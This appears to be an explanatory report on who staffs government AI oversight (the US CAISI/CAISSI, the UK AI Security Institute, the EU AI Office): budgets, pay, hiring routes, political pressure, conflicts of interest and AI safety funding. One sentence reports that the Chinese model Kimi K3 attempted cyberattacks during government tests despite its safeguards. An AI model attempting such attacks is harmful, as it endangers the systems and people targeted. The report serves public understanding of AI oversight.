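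The teams that closed predated Ford's strategy by two years and didn't depend on it, so their closure doesn't show that the strategy failed. But in the spring of 2025, people who had trained in public interest technology for a federal career had fewer places to work and were competing with experienced people who had just lost their jobs.

### How technologists in non-profits describe their work

Knodel and colleagues, who are practitioners themselves, studied technologists in non-profit advocacy organizations rather than government. They did the research at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy non-profit. They interviewed 11 people in 2021, most of them senior and eight in the United States. In August 2023 they discussed the results with a group of 20, including eight of the original 11.

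The people Knodel and colleagues interviewed had no standard route into the work. One said the field still had no good model for people who wanted to do this with their lives, and that "we're all creating our own way forward." Another complained that "people have no clue that this role exists." Several hesitated to call themselves technologists because they hadn't studied computing. An earlier survey that Knodel and colleagues cite, *#MoreThanCode* (2018), found that roughly 58% of practitioners didn't use that term for themselves.

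Those who did get a job were often isolated. A non-profit with one technologist may expect her to fix the printers, build the website and advise on privacy law. A non-profit with several may put them in a separate department, where other staff ask them technical questions but leave them out of decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology had this problem itself, and after it began redesigning its chief technologist's job in 2020, it moved its technologists into the teams that worked on particular issues. Interviewees relied heavily on people elsewhere who did similar work, and one said that without those contacts it was "incredibly difficult" to learn.

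People disagreed about who should do the work. One interviewee thought it easier to teach an activist about technology than "to put a heart into an engineer." Some people in the later discussion agreed, pointing to the harm engineers have done when put in charge of subjects like immigration. Others found the remark inaccurate and insulting. Funders who accept the first view might pay for technical courses for activists, while those who accept the second might recruit from computer science departments. Lawyers avoided much of this argument because an activist who wanted to represent people in court had to go to law school anyway.

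Money was a problem at every stage. A civil rights group that lives on grants has to pay a technologist with money from its other work, and it can't match what a company pays. Participants in the 2023 discussion also said that the field lacked rewards and agreed measures of success. The label put off some practitioners in earlier research, who associated it with a Washington-centered, "funder-driven" approach.

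Knodel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a clearer career path, more funding and more chances for its members to meet. People in a profession usually think it needs more money and recognition, and part of this conclusion rests on earlier reports by Freedman Consulting, so it isn't fully independent support for copying the law model. Knodel and colleagues also acknowledge that they interviewed nobody who had tried to enter the field and failed, or who had joined and soon left. If 90 out of 100 people gave up this career within five years, interviews with the other ten would show what those ten found difficult but not why the rest left, which is what a funder most needs to know.

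### Training spread faster than jobs

In 1980, a decade after Ford began funding its general law centers, public interest lawyers had income from fee awards and about $300 million a year in federal money for legal aid, neither of which depended on foundations. Technologists in non-profits have nothing comparable a decade after 2016. In August, Bridgespan's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026) described the field as having "grown into a movement," in an introduction to a conversation with Siegel Family Endowment, but the field still relies heavily on foundations.

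Foundations could pay directly for some parts of the law model, and those were the parts that took hold. Foundations funded courses, fellowships and conferences, which universities readily offered. Student interest appears strong, although it may have been strong already. Foundations couldn't buy a license that employers recognize, a rule that makes organizations hire technologists, or court orders that make the losing side pay for technologists' time.

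Loan forgiveness did carry over, because the federal program isn't limited to lawyers, but it is probably worth less to technologists. A programmer with only a bachelor's degree tends to owe much less than a lawyer but may give up just as much salary.

It is too early to say whether the university programs will last. There are no good figures on how many of the Network's members now pay for their programs themselves, as law schools came to do with clinics. If most do, the fall in grants since 2020 may mean that the foundations succeeded and could withdraw. If most still depend on grants, many of the programs will probably close when the foundations stop funding them.

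## Who does technical AI oversight in government, and how are they recruited?

Probably no more than a few hundred people do technical AI oversight for the American, British and European authorities. Most of the leading AI companies are American, but Britain employs far more government testers than the United States does. To compete with the companies for staff, governments use special pay rules and short appointments, and borrow people from universities and industry.

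### The American and British testing bodies

The table combines official job notices and budget figures with estimates from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026. Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a good deal of AI safety work.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a federal loan | £66 million (about $89 million) |
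| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Advertised technical pay | $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | US citizens | Almost all nationalities |
| Power to make companies cooperate | None | None |

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at just over one-sixth. Most of the difference comes from the $10 million loan, which is spread over two years. Because the loan is temporary, the Associated Press figure better indicates how many permanent staff CAISSI can afford.

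CAISI has to cover many tasks with this $10 million. NIST counts seventeen in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, all assigned by the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and ranging from testing models for dangerous biology to assessing foreign competitors. Divided equally, the money comes to about $590,000 a task. That would pay three scientists at the top of CAISI's pay scale, with nothing left for benefits or computers.

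Both parties in Congress seem willing to spend more. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending.

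The White House has been sympathetic too, at least in public. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," according to FedScoop (2026).

The British government announced another £120 million for AISI in October, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This will raise AISI's annual budget by nearly half if the government spends it over four years, or almost triple it if the government spends it all in one.

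### Who can make a company cooperate?

CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also the industry's main contact in government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The same small staff therefore helps promote American models and looks for dangerous flaws in them. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce exists to encourage economic growth.

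The government doesn't have to act on CAISI's findings either. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models this year, CAISI seems to have tested the models only days before they went offline. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision.

AISI has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, though it may have reported problems privately.

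*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024) says that AISI doesn't certify models as safe. AISI had evaluated 16 models by then, but the paper says it couldn't publish all the results because many contained sensitive material. The paper also reports that the government planned to give AISI a basis in law, which Ilott and Leung considered necessary for its power and independence.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, if necessary, restrict their sale. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and policy officials as well as technical specialists.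 EU staff rules normally require citizenship of a member state, which excludes most people who work at American AI companies.

In the United States, legal powers mostly belong to agencies that don't specialize in AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand a company's internal records and sue it for deceiving customers. A technologist there might work out which records would show that a chatbot company knew its safety claims were false, so the lawyers can demand them. The FTC has an Office of Technology for this kind of work. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set up a similar team, trained other agencies' staff and wrote them a guide to hiring technologists.

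State attorneys general can also investigate companies and sue them under consumer protection laws. A 2025 California law lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from developers of the most advanced models. To prove a violation, the state may need someone who can tell whether the company ran the safety tests it described. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Justice Department to consider training state and local investigators, but only on discrimination by automated systems.

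### Technical staff in Congress

Members of Congress write AI laws with very little technical help. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he says technical talent is especially scarce on the right.

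Congress had more technical help until 1995, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than that on lobbying last year, $48.5 million, though not all of it concerned AI.

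The closest replacement is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, and AI is only one of its subjects. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing." He accepts that Congress won't attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but thinks it could hire many who know far more than the average legislator. Congress can pay for as many as it likes, but few members want to ask for more staff because voters tend to think it is already overstaffed.

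### What the jobs pay

At October 2026 exchange rates, AISI's highest advertised salary is about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the range in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. So a higher salary ceiling than CAISI's can't explain AISI's success in hiring, although the same money probably buys more in London than in San Francisco, where CAISI has one of its offices.

The British government pays AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits more than its ordinary pay rules allow by keeping their base salaries close to the civil service norm and adding extra pay called a "technical allowance." AISI's *Expression of Interest* lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the highest level, and a base of £39,850 and an allowance of at least £25,150 at the lowest. AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base alone, or about £21,600 at the highest level. It would be about £42,000 if the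 allowance counted too.

AI companies pay much more than the government. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus company shares. A CAISI scientist at the top of the pay scale would earn at most two-thirds of that base salary. The salary gap between public interest lawyers and lawyers at private firms was similar in the early 1970s, but public interest lawyers did not also have to give up shares that could be worth more than their salaries.

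Shares can also cause problems for people who do join the government. CAISI's researchers must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that could affect their own investments. A researcher who leaves OpenAI with a large holding may have to sell it before she can test OpenAI's models, which are the ones she knows best.

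### Applying for a job at CAISSI

Federal hiring is normally slow because agencies must score applicants and give preference to military veterans. Where candidates are very scarce, the government can allow "direct hire," which skips both steps. NIST used direct hire for a research scientist at CAISI.

Applicants send a résumé of no more than two pages, and reviewers ignore anything beyond that. They can also answer four short essay questions, which nobody scores, and must certify that they didn't use AI to write the answers. (AISI lets applicants use AI as long as what they submit is true.) A personnel office then checks that each applicant meets the minimum requirements, which include a year of advanced experience with generative AI and a record of peer-reviewed research. A degree doesn't count toward them. The office sends every qualified name to the hiring official, who can choose any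 of them.

Direct hire makes it easier to get a job at NIST but doesn't make the job more secure. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition. It may also impose a one-year trial period, at the end of which the job ends automatically unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest." A researcher who does good work could lose her job because an official forgot or chose not to certify her.

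Job notices on a federal website suit people who already wanted to work in government. Researchers with other job offers may not wait for a notice, so CAISSI also invites people to register their interest at any time. Its San Francisco office helps too, because recruits from local AI companies don't have to move across the country.

The center's small staff includes some well-known researchers, such as Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer reports that many people consider the center's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington.

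### How AISI recruited from the AI companies

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team backed by the prime minister. It put people from leading laboratories in charge. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. Young researchers could join and still have the chance to work for someone they admired, which the special allowance alone wouldn't have given them.

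AISI also offers work that is hard to find at a company. Its staff test unreleased models from several competing developers, while a developer's employees mostly see only their own company's models. AISI staff have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and opportunities to publish, and they have no product to sell. AISI pays for training and conferences.

The AI Security Institute hires technical staff more like a technology company than like the civil service. It asks applicants for a CV and a short statement, then sets one or two tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and holds two to four interviews. Applicants don't have to answer in the rigid format that the civil service often expects. The institute can sponsor visas for technical staff. But the usual security clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest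 often requires ten, so a researcher who has just arrived may not be able to do some of the most sensitive work.

AISI adopted these measures together, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. A government with less money could copy the interviews and the visas fairly cheaply, but it couldn't easily offer the computing power or persuade companies to share unreleased models.

Keeping senior people has been harder. By November 2026, AISI's careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Three departures don't prove a general retention problem at AISI, and a few years is a normal stay in the AI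 industry. But a body that relies on famous scientists to attract staff has to keep finding new ones. In November, the careers page listed no open technical jobs, despite the large increase the government had just announced.

### Temporary staff and fellows

A government can also borrow an expert who wouldn't leave her employer permanently. The main arrangements differ in who chooses her and who pays.

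| Route | Who selects | Who pays | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment from an American university or non-profit | The agency and the home employer | Either or both, by agreement | Up to two years, renewable to four |
| NIST research associate | NIST and a partner university | The university handles salary and benefits | Varies |
| Secondment to AISI | AISI, with the home employer's consent | Varies by agreement | 12 to 24 months in one 2024 post |
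| TechCongress | The program, then a congressional office | The program | About a year |
| Horizon | The program, then the host | Usually the program | Up to two years |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 covers the first route, borrowing staff from institutions such as universities. Suppose a university pays a professor $180,000 and a federal agency can afford only $120,000. The agency can pay that much toward her salary while the university covers the rest. She can return to her old job afterward, which is safer for her than resigning, and the agency gets someone it couldn't have hired. But the university has to agree to lose her for a year or two, and the agency has to train a replacement when she leaves.

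Research associates at NIST work alongside its own scientists but get their salary and benefits through a university. For associate positions in its computing laboratory, NIST prefers US citizens but encourages non-citizens to apply. Many AI researchers in America aren't citizens, so arrangements like this could help the government work with people it can't hire directly. CAISI hires its own staff, takes guest researchers and works with non-profits.

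In a secondment, a company or other organization lends an employee to the government. AISI's parent department offers year-long fellowships of this kind for people in industry. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, advertised a technical post at £105,000 to £135,000 for someone on secondment or on loan from another part of government. The post was exempt from the civil service's usual requirement of open competition. An engineer seconded from an AI company would bring recent knowledge of how it builds models. She would also know that she was returning to the company, which is a good reason not to assign her to work on its products.

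Technology fellowships resemble the ones that pay for a lawyer's first public interest job. TechCongress selects and pays technologists, who then interview with congressional offices for a placement. Horizon places fellows in federal agencies as well as in Congress. A congressional office gets a technical adviser without cutting other staff, but some critics object to the fellowships' links with the technology industry.

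As with the legal fellowships, the fellow can stay on only if her host finds the money to pay her. Kosar thinks fellowships are useful, especially if they persuade people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on private money for experts "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself."

The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains people who already work in Congress or the administration, so they don't need a new post afterward. A short course can teach them which questions to ask a company, but it won't equip them to check the answers by testing a model.

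### The Biden-era hiring drive

The Biden administration tried to bring in technical staff across the whole government. In October 2023 President Biden's order on AI created a task force to speed up hiring. It told agencies which special hiring powers and pay incentives they could use, and it brought recruiters and technical managers together to share what worked. It also expanded existing programs that placed technologists in agencies for limited terms, including the US Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows. Mulligan and Bamberger report that these programs had made more than 200 hires by the end of July 2024. (Mulligan was a senior White House technology official at the time.)

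The total is a poor measure of oversight staff, because it includes people who helped agencies use AI. The Department of Homeland Security hired nearly fifty AI specialists and supporting staff for work such as fighting fentanyl smuggling and processing immigration cases. Someone who builds software for immigration officers may be very good at AI but never check whether a company's new model is dangerous. The total also leaves out departures, and many of the new staff had joined on temporary terms just before a change of president.

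The administration also planned a reserve of outside experts whom agencies could call on for short projects. One office would have hired and vetted each expert once for all agencies, so that an agency that needed a chemist for six weeks wouldn't have to spend months on paperwork. The reserve was still not operating when Biden left office.

### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration closed 18F and took over the US Digital Service, then began recruiting its own technologists. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, which plans to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. Federal agencies employ them at expected salaries of about $150,000 to $200,000, so an early-career engineer could earn as much as a senior scientist at CAISI.

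Most Tech Force jobs involve building and modernizing government systems rather than overseeing AI companies. Some of those companies are partners in the program and can nominate their own employees to work in government temporarily. They have also agreed to consider the program's graduates for jobs, which makes two years of public service less risky for a young engineer's career. This arrangement would be more awkward for AI testers, who might be evaluating the companies they hoped would hire them.

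## Who can influence or remove government AI staff?

Only the government can dismiss its own AI testers, but companies can delay their work by withholding a model, or offer them better jobs. Private funders can also have influence, because they pay some of the advisers who explain AI to legislators. Government pressure is the best documented of the three, because the American testing center has faced so much of it since 2025.

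### The 2025 threat to new staff

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. President Trump repealed the executive order behind it on his first day back in office, but the institute survived.

In February 2025 the institute's staff learned that they might lose their jobs. The administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government because they are easier to fire than other staff. These are typically people in their first year or two in a job, including people who have just been promoted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. The institute was little more than a year old and was bound to have many of them, which is why GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* considered it especially vulnerable. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that as many as 500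 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees would be dismissed, and judged the institute "effectively done for."

That prediction was wrong. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidize chip factories, and none were technical staff. But the testers had spent two weeks expecting to be fired, and potential recruits could read about it.

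Other agencies did dismiss their scientists. *One Year After Unlawful Federal Firings, a New Survey Documents the Damage* (Tyagi, 2026) describes a marine biologist whose training was supported by a $180,000 government scholarship. A few months after she started work at a federal marine sanctuary, she received an email saying her skills were "no longer necessary," and she had an hour or two to clear her office. A government that pays to train AI testers could waste its money in the same way by dismissing them.

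In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." Stanciuc (2026) calls the change more than cosmetic in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. MacKenzie saw the old mission continuing under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MacKenzie seems to have been closer to the truth about the testers' work, since Transformer's sources said a year later that testing had gone on much as before. By October 2026 the center had a third name, CAISSI, which includes the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

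### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

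The Commerce Department gave a blander account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. At the time, the administration was fighting with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. The defense secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

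Someone who has just left Anthropic has a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models or its rivals'. The usual remedy is to sell any shares and leave decisions about the company to a deputy, but none of these accounts mentions an attempt to arrange that. Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July, so the problem seems to have been the administration's quarrel with one company rather than a general objection to hiring from industry.

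Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. An official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the White House "abruptly ousted" both men (Khanna, 2026). There is no public evidence that Fall was ousted, and Khanna writes elsewhere in the letter that Fall resigned.

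NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't by November. But a long vacancy doesn't prove political interference. The British institute, AISI, also took on an interim director in September 2025, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

### The halt in published reports

In an order signed on June 2, 2026, Trump asked AI companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. He also told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

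A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

There is a good argument for keeping some results secret, because a report explaining exactly how a model broke into a bank's software would help other attackers. AISI withholds sensitive findings too. But a tester can usually publish that a model is dangerous without publishing the details that would help someone misuse it. In May, before the order, the Commerce Department also took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Transformer found no explanation for the removal.

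Politicians from both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The halt was partial. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. In July, CAISI and AISI published preliminary findings on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan. If CAISI now publishes only on foreign models, its reports leave out the products Americans are more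 likely to use.

### Closer to the White House

In October a White House official told the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

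According to ABC News, critics of the move fear the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters think access to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

The supporters have a point, because independence from the White House had not given the center much influence. According to Transformer, the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, not from the center's tests. AISI's influence also comes partly from its closeness to the prime minister, since Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time.

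But an official who advises the president well in private may have to give up informing the public. A White House that has just approved a model won't want its own testers to announce a serious flaw in it. AISI, though, could be close to the prime minister and still publish. The center's move would look much less worrying if it resumed publishing unfavorable results about American models.

### How much would a law protect them?

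The bill that the House science committee approved in June would establish the center in law, which Transformer argues would help insulate it from politics. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would make it harder for a president to close the center. But it would not have protected Burns's job, because the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

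The bill has some useful provisions. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. But the bill would allow the director to publish evaluations without requiring it. The center would have no power to regulate, and the section would expire after five years. Even the Legal Services Corporation, whose board members a president could not freely remove, spent the 1980s under a board hostile to its work.

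The law already gives ordinary staff in all three places more protection than it gives the center's director.

| | CAISSI | AISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it began | Commerce Department decision | Government team, without an act of Parliament | European Commission decision |
| If a permanent employee is fired | Appeal to a federal board | Claim for unfair dismissal | Challenge in the EU's courts |
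| Main gap | Trial periods and fixed terms | Short service and fixed terms | Fixed-term contracts |

In the United States, career employees who have finished their trial period can appeal their removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But for about half of 2025, after Trump dismissed a member, the board had too few members to decide cases. Employees whose four-year terms expire generally cannot appeal.

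AISI's staff are civil servants, and by convention British ministers don't choose or fire individual officials. But a civil servant who wins an unfair dismissal case usually gets money rather than her job back. Ministers also have plenty of power over the institute as a whole, and in February 2025 they changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" without asking Parliament.

The European AI Office probably offers its permanent officials the strongest protection. The Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as misconduct or incompetence, and EU staff rules forbid them to take instructions from any national government. However, many of the office's technology specialists are on contracts limited to six years in total. The office is also part of the Commission, which has to negotiate trade with the United States and wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. Its specialists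 are well protected from pressure by a national government such as France's, but much less so if the Commission changes its mind.

### What companies can withhold

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the American center in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover tests before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and the center renegotiated those agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives.

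A company that regrets signing can weaken the testing without leaving the agreement, for example by handing over a model three days before launch instead of thirty. The testers would have time to run their automated questions, but not to try the hundreds of approaches that a determined attacker would. If they found nothing, their report would look much the same as one from a thorough test.

There is no public sign that a company has punished the center in this way, and in June OpenAI asked the federal government to strengthen it. A developer that expects to do well in testing benefits from a tester people trust, and it may prefer one federal tester to fifty state regulators. But the House bill would give companies more control over what the public learns. The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no government could use that information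 to regulate the company's related activities.

Companies can also bypass the government's testers by appealing to the president, and those with access to him have little need to pressure the testers. Transformer lists several business leaders among the people who had influence with the president when the government blocked Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

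### Old shares and future jobs

Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is a realistic way to hire people who could earn far more elsewhere. But a tester hired this way will be looking for another job in a few years, probably at one of the companies whose models she tests. Even without a bribe, she may avoid challenging a likely employer over a borderline result.

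Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a new team on policy and internal governance. He had often criticized both the industry and the government in public, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), and this evidently didn't stop OpenAI from hiring him. But other officials can't be sure that a company will tolerate such criticism from them.

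Shares create a similar problem for people moving the other way. A tester who kept shares in her old company could lose money by reporting harshly on it and make money by reporting harshly on a rival. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before they would have become his to keep. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Many people will find his warnings more credible because he gave up the money.

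American law is fairly strict about officials' shares. It is a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, with an exemption for up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the company concerned. Shares in a private company get no such exemption, so Anthropic's stock market listing made it slightly easier for officials to keep a few of its shares. An official who has to sell can get permission to postpone the capital gains tax. Agencies can also waive the conflict-of-interest rule, as the White House did for David Sacks, a technology investor who became its AI adviser.

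A separate rule generally bars new officials for a year from working on matters involving their former employer, unless their agency decides otherwise. The rule is sensible, but it hurts a tiny center that hired someone from OpenAI for her knowledge of OpenAI's models.

The rules on later jobs are weaker. An official who applies to a company must stop working on matters that affect it. After she leaves, she can never represent the company to the government on a specific matter she handled. But she can still take the job and advise her new colleagues on how the government tests models. British rules can make officials wait up to two years before taking certain jobs. EU staff have to declare new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

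Secondments are harder to police because the employee is still employed by the company that lent her. US conflict-of-interest law treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, so an engineer on loan from an AI company could not lawfully test that company's models without a waiver. But this rule doesn't prevent her from returning to the company with what she learned about its competitors.

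### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

Funders have less influence at CAISI and AISI, which pay their regular staff with public money, than in Congress, where private programs pay some of the technical advisers.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding a network of AI advisers in Washington. It had helped fund the launch of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and some of the institute's fellows worked for legislators who were writing AI rules.

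Critics accused a single billionaire's foundation of steering Congress toward speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also thought the policies it favored, such as licensing for the most powerful models, would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

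Horizon replied that its fellowships did not promote any policy agenda. Open Philanthropy and Horizon described themselves as separate organizations and said that the foundation did not choose where the fellows worked. The fellows also took their orders from the offices that hosted them.

Both sides could be right about the facts. A funder can influence the advice legislators get without picking the fellows or telling them what to write, if it picks a program that attracts people who already share its concerns. Ford did much the same when it approved the law centers' boards and left the lawsuits to them. But the critics did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit Open Philanthropy. A legislator can also ignore a fellow's advice if she distrusts it, though she may have no other technical adviser to compare it with.

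The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. This would bar AI fellows from most of the work they came to do. Technology companies would be no better as funders. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were supporting another set of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

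### How much AI safety money comes from AI companies?

Nobody publishes complete figures on who funds AI safety work. Probably more than half of the philanthropic money has come from donors who have owned part of an AI developer, although most of them first got rich in other ways.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their fortune came mainly from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, made his first fortune from Skype, then invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round.

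The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded AI safety through a charity that collapsed along with FTX in 2022. Some grantees never received the money the charity had promised them, and others had to worry about returning what they had received. The Future of Life Institute is the main exception among large funders, since most of its money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune from the Ethereum network.

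Anthropic's stock market listing will probably make the field much more dependent on AI wealth. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees had pledged shares worth billions.

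At that valuation, a founder with 1% of the company would own $17.5 billion and would have pledged $14 billion of it to charity. Open Philanthropy gave away a little over $4 billion, across all causes, in its first decade or so. The founders may give most of their money to global health or something else. Insiders also usually can't sell until several months after a listing. But even a small fraction of these pledges would exceed everything donors now spend on AI safety. OpenAI's non-profit parent, which owned about a quarter of the company in late 2025, could be just as important. It promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI.

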